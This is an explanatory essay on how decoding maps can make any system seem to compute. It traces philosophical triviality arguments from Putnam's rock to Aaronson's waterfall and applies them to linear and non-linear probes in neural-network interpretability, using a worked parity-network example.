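# When the Decoding Map Does the Computation Instead of the Neural Network

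## What a decoding map is, and how it can make any system seem to compute

A decoding map is a function from the physical states of a system to the states of an algorithm. Anyone who claims that a brain, a cell or a neural network runs some algorithm relies on such a map, whether or not they write it down. If the map is powerful enough, it can carry out the algorithm by itself, and the person making the claim then mistakenly credits the system with computation done by the map. Philosophers of mind have argued over this possibility since the late 1970s. It has since become a practical problem in interpretability research, which studies what trained neural networks do internally, because researchers there often fit the map by machine learning, and a fitted map can itself be a neural network.

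A neural network is a stack of layers, each a row of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. The units' values for a given input are the network's activations, and a full record of what happened on that input is a long list of these numbers. The states of an algorithm have descriptions such as "the carry is 1", "these two shapes match" or "the count so far is odd", but activations do not come with such descriptions. Anyone who claims that a network adds numbers by carrying must therefore supply a decoding map that specifies which patterns of activation count as a carry of 1 and which count as a carry of 0. However closely they examine the network, they still need this map, because without it the claim does not specify which activations would make it true or false.

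The designer of an ordinary computer decides in advance which physical states stand for which logical ones and builds the device around that decision. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) calls such machines constructed computers. Nobody made that decision for brains, insect colonies or turbulent fluids, so the scientist has to infer a decoding or impose one. A trained network is a mixed case. People fix the meaning of its inputs and outputs beforehand, but a training procedure sets the weights in between, and nobody chooses what the activations in the middle layers stand for. An investigator studying those layers is in much the same position as a neuroscientist, but has the large advantage of being able to record and change every unit.

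The map has to respect how states change. Write f(x) for the state that the system reaches from state x, g(y) for the state that the algorithm reaches from state y, and D for the decoding map. Wolpert and Korbel's condition then comes to this:

D(f(x)) = g(D(x)) for every state x that D decodes.

Running the system and then decoding must give the same result as decoding and then running the algorithm. Many physical states may decode to the same algorithm state. If the states before and after a step are of different kinds, as with a network's input and its first layer, D includes a separate map for each kind.

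A system implements an algorithm when it really runs that algorithm. On the simplest theory, a system implements an algorithm if some D satisfies the equation. *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out this "simple mapping account" and explains that it is appealing because it needs only the familiar notion of a structure-preserving map and covers a wide range of computational models. But philosophers widely reject it, and a very small network is enough to show why.

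### A network that copies

A hypothetical network, which we will call the copying network, receives eight bits. Its first layer has eight units, each of which copies one input bit. The later layers compute the parity of the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an investigator wants to know how early in this network parity appears. The first layer only copies the eight input bits. She builds a decoder that combines that layer's eight activations with XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree. Chaining XOR through eight bits gives their parity, so her decoder is right on all 256 possible inputs. The decoder performs all seven XOR operations, yet under the simple mapping account the first layer counts as having computed parity. Checking the network's output wouldn't reveal the error, because the network does compute parity in later layers.

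The decoder's perfect score shows that the first layer keeps the information needed to determine parity. If one of the layer's units were dead, no decoder could do better than chance when all inputs are equally likely, because parity depends on every bit. But the score does not show which function of the bits the layer computes. For each of the 2^256 ways of assigning a yes or a no to the 256 inputs, some decoder can read the assignment off the copied bits without error.

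*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) describes an even more extreme case, a network with a single stable state. An analyst who is free to choose the encoding can declare that this state stands for whatever makes a given set of logical statements true. The network then "encodes" those statements, but the analyst could have made it "encode" any other set in the same way.

### The permutation construction

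The general argument behind these examples is a triviality argument, which aims to show that nearly every system implements nearly every algorithm under a given definition of implementation. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a version that uses almost no formalism. His example is a waterfall, but any physical process with enough states would work.

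We can pick n possible initial states of the waterfall and call them s₁ to sₙ. The laws of physics carry each initial state sᵢ to a final state tᵢ. If the laws are reversible, the n final states are all different. We then choose any permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n, meaning any rule that shuffles them, and label each initial state sᵢ with i and its final state tᵢ with σ(i). To "compute" σ(3), we start the waterfall in the state labeled 3, let the water fall, and read the label on the final state. That label will be σ(3) whichever permutation we chose.

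A system with four states is small enough to show the trick in a table. The physical process is the same throughout, and only the labels on the final states differ.

| State before | Its label | State after | Its label, for "add one and wrap round" | Its label, for "reverse the order" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | t₁ | 2 | 4 |
| s₂ | 2 | t₂ | 3 | 3 |
| s₃ | 3 | t₃ | 4 | 2 |
| s₄ | 4 | t₄ | 1 | 1 |

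All the information about σ comes from the labels, and none comes from the waterfall. Once the initial labels are fixed, there are n! ways to put n labels on the final states (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so picking one takes log₂(n!) bits. For n = 8, there are 40,320 labellings, and picking one takes 15.3 bits. There are also 40,320 permutations of eight things, so specifying an arbitrary σ takes 15.3 bits too. Given the physical process, the labelling determines σ and σ determines the labelling. The number of bits grows quickly with the number of states, reaching about 1,684 for 256 states. A regular permutation such as "add one" has a much shorter description than an arbitrary one, but the labelling then has the same short description.

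The copying network is an example of the same construction. Parity by itself is not a permutation, because half of the 256 inputs share each answer. Keeping the first seven bits and replacing the eighth with the parity of all eight gives a permutation, because the original eighth bit can be recovered from the first seven and the parity. Copying reversibly maps the 256 input patterns to 256 activation patterns, so an analyst can relabel the activation patterns to make the copying layer "compute" this permutation. The investigator's XOR decoder is that relabelling with the first seven bits discarded.

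### A bucket, a rock and a wall

Philosophers first made arguments of this kind about functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right causal organisation, whatever the material. Ian Hinckfuss raised the example of a bucket of water in a discussion in 1978, and William Lycan published it three years later. So much goes on among the molecules in the bucket that the water might, by chance, briefly take on the functional organisation of a human being. A functionalist would apparently have to accept that the bucket had a mind for as long as the coincidence lasted.

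In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam gave a proof that does not depend on coincidence. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs it. The proof can be illustrated with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Because the rock is exposed to outside radiation and gravity, its complete physical state never repeats, so the seven minutes can be divided into seven stages that share no physical state. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for what follows each. Putnam's automaton alternates between states A and B. If A is defined as "stage 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B as "stage 2, 4 or 6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

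Putnam concluded that computational functionalism cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind. He did not extend the full result to automata with inputs and outputs, because an analyst cannot assign those at will. He argued instead that every system with the right input-output behaviour implements such an automaton, whatever happens inside the system. Functionalism would then reduce to behaviourism, the doctrine it was supposed to improve on.

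The best-known remark in the debate comes from Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same structure as the program. Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result, but would not answer his main objection, which was that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass. Somebody has to treat a physical state as a 0, so in his view no one could ever discover that a brain is intrinsically a digital computer.

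A reader can accept much of Searle's argument and still judge a claim about a network. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) distinguishes the meaning of a hidden activation, which may vary between observers, from its effect on later activations and on the network's behaviour, which belongs to the network's physical organisation. Searle conflated the two. Whether a stated map satisfies a stated condition on a given network is also a matter of fact, even though a person chose the map. Putnam's argument is a more serious threat because it implies that everything satisfies the condition.

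### Chalmers's two conditions

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen authors who have responded to arguments of this kind, including Chalmers. Chalmers objects that Putnam showed only what the rock did on one occasion. An automaton's rule covers what would happen in any of its states. If the rule takes A to B, a system implements the automaton only if it would go from any state that decodes to A, however it got there, to a state that decodes to B. Chalmers does not use the more obvious reply, that "stage 1, 3, 5 or 7" is not a natural state of a rock, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

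The rock fails on two counts. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that Putnam's map does not cover, so even the transitions that did occur are unreliable. And if the automaton also has states C and D that did not occur during the seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam matched only a trace, the sequence of states from a single run, which leaves out most of the machine.

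In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop argues against this reply. He points out that every open system still goes through the trace of the automaton's run over a finite period, and he denies that transitions that never happened can matter. This dispute is about minds, and its outcome matters less to someone studying a neural network, because she can run the network again on any input and would have no use for a claim about an algorithm that held for only one.

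Chalmers then shows how little a system needs to meet his counterfactual condition. Suppose a rock has a clock, meaning any part that runs reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone sets it. The clock supplies reliable transitions, and the dial supplies spare states to stand for the automaton states that the actual run did not reach. Any system with both implements every automaton that has no inputs. Automata with inputs require more, because the system must also respond correctly to inputs it did not receive. Adding an input memory, which goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, is enough. The analyst works out which state the automaton would be in after each sequence and assigns that state to the corresponding memory state.

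Chalmers compares two machines that output zero for every input. One outputs zero directly, while the other first runs an exhaustive calculation to test whether the input is prime. If the simple machine is given a dial and an input memory, it implements the prime-tester under this definition and satisfies every counterfactual required. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive and does not try to explain it away.

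The first layer of the copying network is an input memory. The investigator's decoder gives the right parity on inputs nobody has tried, so it satisfies the counterfactual condition.

Chalmers's remedy was to switch to combinatorial-state automata, in which each state is a list of components and each component has its own rule for how it depends on the previous components and inputs. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, each region must have its own part of the map, and the right transitions must follow from every combination of component states. These conditions are much harder to meet. Suppose the algorithm has three components, and each of three regions only records its own past and the inputs. The first region has no information about the earlier states of the other two, so if the first component should depend on them, no map from that region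 can give the right value for every combination.

A contrived system can meet even this requirement if every region records the full contents of all the regions at every step. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system implements a complex automaton in this way. He still would not count such a system as a genuine implementation, and he suggests adding a clause to the definition, perhaps one requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the wording to others. The growth in record length is a weaker safeguard for neural networks than for brains because it depends on long runs. A three-component algorithm that finishes in four steps needs records only 81 times as long as at the start.

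### What the conditions leave open

The condition about separate regions does rule out some claims about the copying network. For example, it rules out the claim that the first layer holds the eight bits and also, as a ninth component, their parity. The ninth component needs its own region, but the eight bits already use all eight units.

But an algorithm can compute the parity of eight bits in two stages. It first takes the XOR of bits 1 and 2, of bits 3 and 4, of bits 5 and 6, and of bits 7 and 8, and then combines the four results. Its intermediate state therefore has four components. We can assign each component to a separate pair of first-layer units and decode the pair by XOR, so that 01 and 10 count as 1 while 00 and 11 count as 0. Each input then produces the right four values. An experimenter can also reset any pair independently of the rest, and the later layers will output the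 parity that the algorithm would give. This mapping meets all of Chalmers's conditions, even though the first layer only copies its input and the decoding map performs four of the algorithm's seven XOR operations.

The problem is worse if the units are grouped into two regions of four, because the map then performs six of the seven operations and the network performs only one. A clause requiring uniform mechanisms probably wouldn't help, because copying is the same mechanism for every input. Chalmers's conditions restrict which region each part of the map may read, and they require the map's outputs to be correct under all circumstances, but they don't restrict what the map may compute from the activations it reads.

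It is also hard to keep the regions separate in trained networks, which tend to spread each piece of information over many units and to use each unit for several pieces. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network trained to output whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (the objects match in both pairs or in neither). The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. Researchers could not find its intermediate values in separate groups of units, but they did find them after rotating a layer's activation space, which describes the same activations along new axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the analyst re-describe the activations before looking for separate components. Chalmers had noticed a similar problem in computers with virtual memory, where the physical location of a variable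 changes from moment to moment, and he allowed that a looser condition might do.

Loosening Chalmers's original condition lets the map do some of the computation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit on four input bits, built from XNOR gates, which output 1 when two bits agree. The algorithm computes B₁, whether the first two bits agree, and B₂, whether the last two agree, and then whether B₁ and B₂ agree. The circuit has one variable equal to B₁ and another equal to the final answer, but none equal to B₂. An analyst can still recover B₂ by taking the XNOR of those two variables. With that re-description, the circuit passes as an implementation of the algorithm, although one of the algorithm's three steps takes place in the map. The original condition would have ruled this out because B₂ has no region to itself.

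Geiger and colleagues accept such cases as implementations in a minimal sense but doubt that they always explain much. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions and with no restriction on the re-description, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it in this minimal sense.

According to Wolpert and Korbel, most people who make claims about computation also require that the map not hide any non-trivial computation, though they almost never say so. Wolpert and Korbel give the extreme case of an encoding that already contains the final answer, so that the system only has to leave its state unchanged. The copying layer also leaves its eight bits unchanged, but its answer comes from the decoding. In reply to his own waterfall example, Aaronson tries to turn this unstated rule into a test by asking whether the waterfall saves any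 work for the person who does the encoding and decoding.

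## Could the decoder do the job without the network?

To get chess moves out of a waterfall, a player would need one procedure that turns a chess position into an initial state of the water and another that turns the final state into a good move. Aaronson (2011) requires both to be efficient. In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take, a procedure is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Together the two procedures would form a reduction from chess to waterfalls, meaning a way to solve one problem with the help of a device that solves the other. Complexity theorists call such a device an oracle and assume that it answers questions of its own kind immediately, regardless of how it works.

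The exact form of these procedures depends on the detailed physics of waterfalls and on how we choose to write down the states of the water. Aaronson still finds it overwhelmingly likely that they would solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is another program that plays equally well, uses similar time and memory, and never consults it. The conjecture also covers programs that consult the waterfall many times and use each final state to choose the next initial state.

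The permutation construction is an easy case because the analyst must work out the right move for every position before labelling the final states. Once she has done that, she can look up the move without using the waterfall. A chess computer's user, by contrast, only types in a position and reads a move off the screen, which wouldn't produce good moves if the computer were switched off. If the conjecture holds, the difference between the waterfall and the computer is a fact about the computational resources programs need, and it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the water.

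### Why the map must be weaker than the problem

Complexity theorists had already encountered reductions that solve the whole problem themselves. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. Theorists wanted to identify the hardest problems in P the same way, but polynomial-time reductions would make every problem in P "P-complete". The reduction would have enough time to solve the problem without using its oracle.

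Theorists avoid this problem by weakening the reduction. One popular choice is a log-space reduction, which is computed by a machine whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that means about 20 bits of memory. This is too little to store the input, so the machine reads the input from a separate read-only tape. Theorists strongly believe that log-space machines cannot solve every problem in P, though nobody has proved it.

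Aaronson applies this to debates about what a system computes. Someone who claims that a chess-playing computation is equivalent to a waterfall simulation has to produce the maps between them. The claim is empty unless a model of computation too weak to play chess or simulate the waterfall can compute those maps.

For the copying network, limiting the map to log-space would not be nearly strict enough. A log-space machine can find the parity of any string of bits by reading from left to right, flipping one stored bit at every 1, and using the rest of its memory to keep its place. How weak the map must be therefore depends on the algorithm, since a limit that is strict enough for chess may still let the map compute parity by itself.

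### The dispute over the 2,3 Turing machine

A public argument in 2007 showed how hard it can be to agree that a map is weak enough. A Turing machine has a head that is always in one of a few states and moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. A universal machine can carry out any computation, given a suitable pattern on its tape. Stephen Wolfram had offered $25,000 to whoever settled whether a particular machine with two states and three symbols was universal. That October, he announced in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved* (Wolfram, 2007) that Alex Smith, a 20-year-old undergraduate in Birmingham, had proved that it was.

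Smith's first draft fell short because setting up each program for the little machine in effect required a separate universal computer. In the winning version, the tape starts with an infinite pattern that never repeats, but a non-universal procedure can write it. Wolfram concluded that the universal computation must be happening in the machine and not in the encoding.

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, rejected the inference. In *Smallest universal machine* (2007), he took the proof's argument to be that the machine is universal because it and its encoder are universal together and the encoder alone is not. He answered with pushdown automata, machines whose only memory is a stack from which they can read just the top item. A single pushdown automaton is not universal, but two together are, because one stack can hold the part of a Turing machine's tape to the left of the head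 and the other the part to the right. The reasoning Pratt attributed to the proof would imply that each automaton is universal because its partner isn't.

In a longer thread on the same mailing list, Smith (2007) replied in *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* that information travels only one way in his system. The encoder writes the tape and then stops, and two pushdown automata joined this way are not universal.

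One-way traffic does not settle the matter, however. In the same thread, Rob van Glabbeek (2007) described a machine that only looks things up. He imagined somebody writing an endless tape by running a universal machine U on input i for t steps, for every pair of numbers i and t. If U halts within t steps, the writer adds a block of i copies of the letter a, and otherwise some filler. To find out whether U halts on input k, van Glabbeek's machine searches the tape for a block of exactly k copies. It has three states and five symbols and can only compare lengths, yet it halts exactly when U halts on k. Each run of U has a step limit fixed in advance, so by the standard used for the prize, the writing procedure is not universal either.

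Smith answered that van Glabbeek's encoder runs a program, while his own only processes the program's text. The most complicated operation in Smith's encoding was a simple rule for updating rows of cells, and a known formula gives any later row without running the rule.

The participants disagreed about how much work the encoding could do. Pratt was willing to accept a repeating pattern on the tape, since a machine with a few more states could write it. But he compared a tape that already lists which programs halt to a textbook smuggled into an exam. Smith's pattern fell between the two, and Pratt, in *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy* (2007), still found it suspicious. Theorists could not forbid the encoding to do any work, because that would exclude a machine they rightly count as universal. Pratt cited a result by Frances Yao on machines whose only memory is two counters. Such a machine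 can compute any computable function in an encoded form but is too weak to decode the output.

Intuition about which systems are too weak to be universal is also unreliable. Pratt gave the example of a Turing machine that can write 1s but never 0s. Such a machine can be universal, even though it looks certain to fill its tape with 1s.

In *Simple Turing Machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (2007), Wolfram suggested that there might be a hierarchy of levels of universality, depending on how much computation it takes to prepare the input. Specialists have since classed Smith's result as a weak form of universality. Investigators could usefully qualify claims about neural networks in a similar way, by stating what a network computes for a decoder of a given power.

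### Comparing decoders with and without the activations

An investigator can use Aaronson's conjecture to test whether a decoder's success is evidence that the network did the computation. She caps the resources a decoder can use, such as the number of operations. Within that limit, she looks for the most accurate decoder given both the network's input and its activations, and the most accurate one given only the input. If the two are equally accurate, the activations have saved the decoder no work, and the first decoder's success is no reason to credit the network with the computation. Both decoders get the input because layers often discard information, and a decoder given only the activations could be less accurate for that reason alone.

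We can work out the result exactly for the copying network. Suppose a decoder consists of gates that each take two bits and output one. A decoder with k gates can use at most k + 1 bits. With six gates or fewer, it leaves out at least one of the eight input bits, so its output matches the parity on exactly half of the 256 inputs. Suppose also that one of the network's later layers holds the XORs of four pairs of bits, the next combines these into two, and the final layer holds the parity. The table gives the best possible accuracy.

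| Gates allowed | Input only | Input and copying layer | Input and layer of four XORs | Input and layer of two XORs | Input and final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 6 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The copying layer doesn't improve on the bare input at any budget. The layer of four XORs does, but only for decoders with three to six gates. At seven gates all the columns are the same, because the decoder can solve the whole problem by itself. Every problem in P is "P-complete" under polynomial-time reductions for the same reason, since the reduction can solve the problem. An investigator who tried only large decoders would find no difference between the copying layer and the final layer, so it is important to try several budgets, including small ones.

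In this example we can prove that small input-only decoders fail. With a realistic network, the investigator usually knows only how well the best decoder she trained performs. If an input-only decoder matches the one given activations, she has shown that the task can be done within the budget without the network. If it falls short, she has learned less, because a better search might still find an input-only decoder that works.

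A saving also doesn't show which algorithm produced it. Van Glabbeek's look-up machine would pass this comparison even though it only searches and U's program ran elsewhere. It would pass because his encoder alone cannot determine in every case whether U halts. The answer may always be further along the tape, so the open-ended search has to come from the look-up machine.

A network might count the 1s in its input, one bit at a time, and keep the running total in binary. The last digit of the final total is the parity, so a decoder with no gates can read it off perfectly. The network does compute parity, but it doesn't work by pairing off the bits and taking the XOR of each pair. To support the claim that it does, an investigator would have to show that these intermediate XORs take fewer gates to decode from the network's states than to compute from the input. The XOR of bits 3 and 4 takes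 one gate from the input alone, and using the running totals doesn't reduce that number.

### Objections to the argument

Aaronson has not proved his conjecture, and a proof would have to rule out every way of using falling water. Concluding that a system does help requires believing that no efficient program could do the job without it. Such beliefs can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, said that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

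A critic might also suspect that Aaronson's argument still depends on an observer, because it assumes a "reasonable" way of writing down the waterfall's states. Aaronson replies that every computational problem assumes some format. Factoring would be trivial if people wrote integers as lists of their prime factors, but that has no bearing on how hard the ordinary problem is. Likewise, if writing the waterfall's states in the chosen format required solving chess problems, the task would no longer be just simulating a waterfall.

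This reply works best where people already share a convention, and they share almost none for waterfalls. Networks are an easier case because their designers fix the input format before training and the activations come as plain lists of numbers. An analyst may relabel those numbers however she likes, but the relabelling is then part of the decoder and counts against its budget.

Statements about growth rates are also hard to apply to one finite network. Aaronson raises this problem with chess. On an n-by-n board, the number of steps needed for perfect play provably grows faster than any polynomial. But the ordinary board has a fixed size, so the perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps needed there are a constant, which counts as polynomial. He answers that such absurdly large constants are rare enough in practice for growth rates to keep their explanatory force until someone shows otherwise. That is reasonable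 for a family of problems, but the copying network is fixed at eight inputs. Counting gates avoids the difficulty because it doesn't depend on growth.

Limiting only the decoder's running time would not be enough, because a table with 256 entries gives the parity of eight bits in a single look-up. The conjecture therefore covers memory as well as time. The analyst also filled in the table beforehand, and Manheim, in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, insists that such earlier work still counts when we ask where a computation took place. He proposes that a mapping shows that a system computes only if the mapping is simple compared with the computation.

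The choice of test inputs can also change the conclusion. Aaronson observes that a person will find "Is 432150 composite?" hard if she treats it as a question about large integers in general, but easy if she notices that the number ends in 0. Similarly, if an investigator tested the copying network only on inputs whose last seven bits are 0, parity would equal the first bit. The input-only decoder would then need no gates, and even the final layer would seem to contribute nothing.

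Aaronson's defenders are right that his argument goes beyond Chalmers's reply to Putnam by adding a requirement about how much computation the decoder needs. The copying network shows the difference. Its XOR decoder meets Chalmers's counterfactual condition but fails Aaronson's comparison, because it works just as well on the bare input. Some critics say Aaronson's argument reduces to Chalmers's, since an oracle has to answer correctly whatever the question, which is a counterfactual requirement. They are right that the comparison needs many inputs, because for one particular chess game a written list of moves does as well as any program.

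It is less clear that the amount of computation needed for the mapping matters to the original debate about minds. One reader of Manheim's essay objected that making a map afterwards does not change a bag of popcorn (a stock example, like the rock and the wall). If the right computation is enough for consciousness, and a brain needs no interpreter, it is hard to see why the amount of computation needed to interpret the popcorn should matter. Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong a word. The objection is much weaker against a claim about a neural network, because the question there is how much the network and the decoder each contribute to a correct answer, and the amount of computation each does is directly relevant.

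### Other ways to restrict the map

Philosophers have proposed restrictions that don't depend on how much computation the decoding map does. Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, argues that implementation should be based on bisimulation rather than a one-to-one match between physical and computational states. In a bisimulation, each of two systems can imitate every step of the other, and the states they reach match again. He accepts that this separates causal from computational complexity, because systems with different causal structures can count as implementing the same computation. Geiger and colleagues place their own theory in the line of work that includes Chalmers and Scheutz.

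Ordinary bisimulation does not detect the problem with the copying layer. We can pair each of the layer's activation patterns with its parity and compare the network with a machine that already stores the parity at that point. Both then produce the same output from every matched pair of states, so they count as bisimilar, even though the machine has finished the computation and the network has not started it.

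Peter Godfrey-Smith wanted to limit which physical states an analyst may group together. In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller retells Godfrey-Smith's 2009 example of a bucket of water that serves as a vending machine. A Coke costs 15 cents, and customers drop 5-cent and 10-cent coins into the bucket. Every coin leaves the water in a new state and sends out ripples that disturb the air in a unique way. An output device translates each disturbance into "nothing", "a Coke" or "a Coke and 5 cents change". With this device attached, the bucket behaves exactly like a real vending machine.

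Aaronson's comparison clearly shows that the water in the bucket makes the task harder. Since every disturbance is unique, the output device needs a separate entry for every possible sequence of coins. Without the water, a device could do the same job by recording whether it holds 0, 5 or 10 cents.

Godfrey-Smith would forbid such arbitrary groupings, for instance by requiring that states with the same meaning be physically similar. This would rule out parity in the copying layer, because changing any single bit of a pattern changes its parity, so all eight of its nearest neighbours belong to the other group. But the same rule could reject a genuine computation in a network whose later layers respond the same way to very different patterns.

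Schiller proposes a test that does not depend on resemblance. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if swapping them would not change how the system behaves. The bucket fails because a swap would change the later ripples, and the output device would need rebuilding. The copying layer passes if we judge behavior by the network's answer. Swapping 10000000 for 00000001 leaves the final parity at 1, because the later layers compute it.

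The most detailed proposal is in Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). They call it the robust mapping account in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. Its central condition is that physical states must carry exactly the same information about the unfolding computation as the computational states they map to. Kersten (2026) lists the other conditions in his review, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*. The system's lawful physical behaviour must generate the steps of the computation, and each step must correspond to a lawful physical change. A description that meets all these conditions is "robust", and it is also "strong" if an agent could use the system to compute something.

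According to Kersten, the book uses the information condition to reject an argument, modelled on Chalmers's, in which a physical system appears to implement any finite automaton. The clock in that argument can fail the condition because its states carry too much information. Each clock state occurs only once, so it marks the exact step of the run, whereas the automaton may return to the same state many times.

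The copying layer fails for the same reason if the analyst decodes it as parity alone, because its activations reveal all eight input bits and the parity is only one bit. The condition is demanding, and even a layer that computed the four XORs would fail if it also passed along the original bits, unless the analyst treated the four XOR units as a separate system, which the account allows.

A one-to-one map can also easily satisfy the information condition. For example, it can keep the copying layer's first seven bits and replace the eighth with the parity of all eight. The decoder still performs seven XOR operations to compute that parity, and the condition does not count them.

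## Choosing what the decoder is allowed to compute

Most interpretability researchers restrict the decoder to a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no answer, the decoder compares this sum with a threshold. Researchers usually find the weights by freezing the network, recording its activations on many inputs, labeling each input with the property that interests them, and training the decoder to predict the labels from the activations. A decoder trained this way is called a probe, or a linear probe if it is a linear readout.

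On the copying network, limiting the decoder to linear readouts rules out the XOR decoder, so the investigator doesn't mistake copying for computing parity. No linear readout of the first layer matches the parity on more than 163 of the 256 inputs, or about 64%. The best one outputs "odd" when fewer than four bits are 1 and "even" otherwise. A linear readout of the final layer matches the parity on all 256.

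The limit is also severe. The best linear readout is right on 69% of inputs from the layer of four XORs and on only 75% from the layer of two, by which point the network has performed six of its seven operations. The investigator could detect those six operations by probing for the intermediate XORs, but only if she already suspected they were there.

One reason to limit the decoder to linear maps is to keep it weak. Another is that each unit in the network's next layer also starts with a weighted sum, so a single unit could find anything that a linear readout can find. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, suggest that networks may learn linear codes for the same reason, since one matrix multiplication lets each unit pick out the features it needs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language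 Models* (2026) adds that many networks repeatedly rescale their activations, which may favour storing information in a direction because rescaling doesn't change a direction.

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio based their 2016 case for linear probes on the last layer. Many networks end with a linear step that turns activations into scores for the possible answers, so the earlier layers must put the information into a form that this step can separate. The argument is much weaker for middle layers, because more non-linear steps follow them.

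### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes would be the natural tool if networks stored everything they use as directions in the space of activations. The claim that they do is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes it as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M.

Here f(x) is the list of activations on input x, each aᵢ is a fixed direction, and the number zᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present. A feature might be "this text is in French". Only a few features are active on any one input.

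*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all the features they use linearly, from a weak version, that they represent some of them linearly. The weak version has plenty of support. Researchers have found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal in language models, and pushing the activations along them changes the models' behaviour accordingly. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors* calls the strong version almost certainly false for language models built as transformers, the standard architecture. One counterexample in the survey is the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle.

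A linear readout may not recover a network's features even if the network stores them linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats storage and access as separate claims and proves that linear and non-linear decoders differ in how much they can recover. Suppose two units store three features along directions 120 degrees apart, and only one feature is active at a time. No linear readout can isolate the first feature, because the other two directions span the plane, and any linear readout that is zero along both is zero everywhere. Projecting the activations onto the first direction gives the right value when the first feature is active and a negative number when another one is. A decoder that also replaces negative numbers with zero recovers all three features exactly.

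### A code that linear probes cannot read

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a network whose code departs further from the hypothesis. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a single list of activations, the state, from step to step. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 units and were trained to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. Even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

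The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions in the state. To test this, they replaced the supposed contents of some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the mixed sequence. They then ran the same test with directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both guesses worked for large networks but not for small ones.

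| Units in the network | Directions for single positions | Directions for neighbouring pairs | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column gives the success rate for a third guess, which Csordás and colleagues call an onion representation. A small network uses the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs and marks its position by scale, with later symbols added to the state at smaller scales. This is similar to writing the digits 3 and 7 as the single number 3.7. No fixed weight can recover the second digit from every such number, but anyone who has read the 3 can subtract it and multiply by ten to get 7. The network does something like this when it repeats the sequence. It outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives that output as its next input, and removes the symbol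 from the state, which exposes the next one.

Making the probe non-linear was not enough to read this code. On the 64-unit networks, a linear probe and a feed-forward network both failed when they had to predict the whole sequence at once, while a probe designed to peel off one symbol at a time reached 98%. Someone who tried only the first two might have concluded that the state did not hold the sequence, although the network repeats 97% of sequences from that state alone.

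Csordás and colleagues studied one simple task and one old architecture, and the onion code was the sole solution only in the smallest networks. They suspect that large language models face a similar pressure, since they also pack very many features into relatively few units, but did not test any. The table also shows that onion replacements succeed 94% of the time in the largest networks, which do have separate directions for each position, so a successful replacement does not show that a network relies on an onion code.

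### A code that became linear when the labels changed

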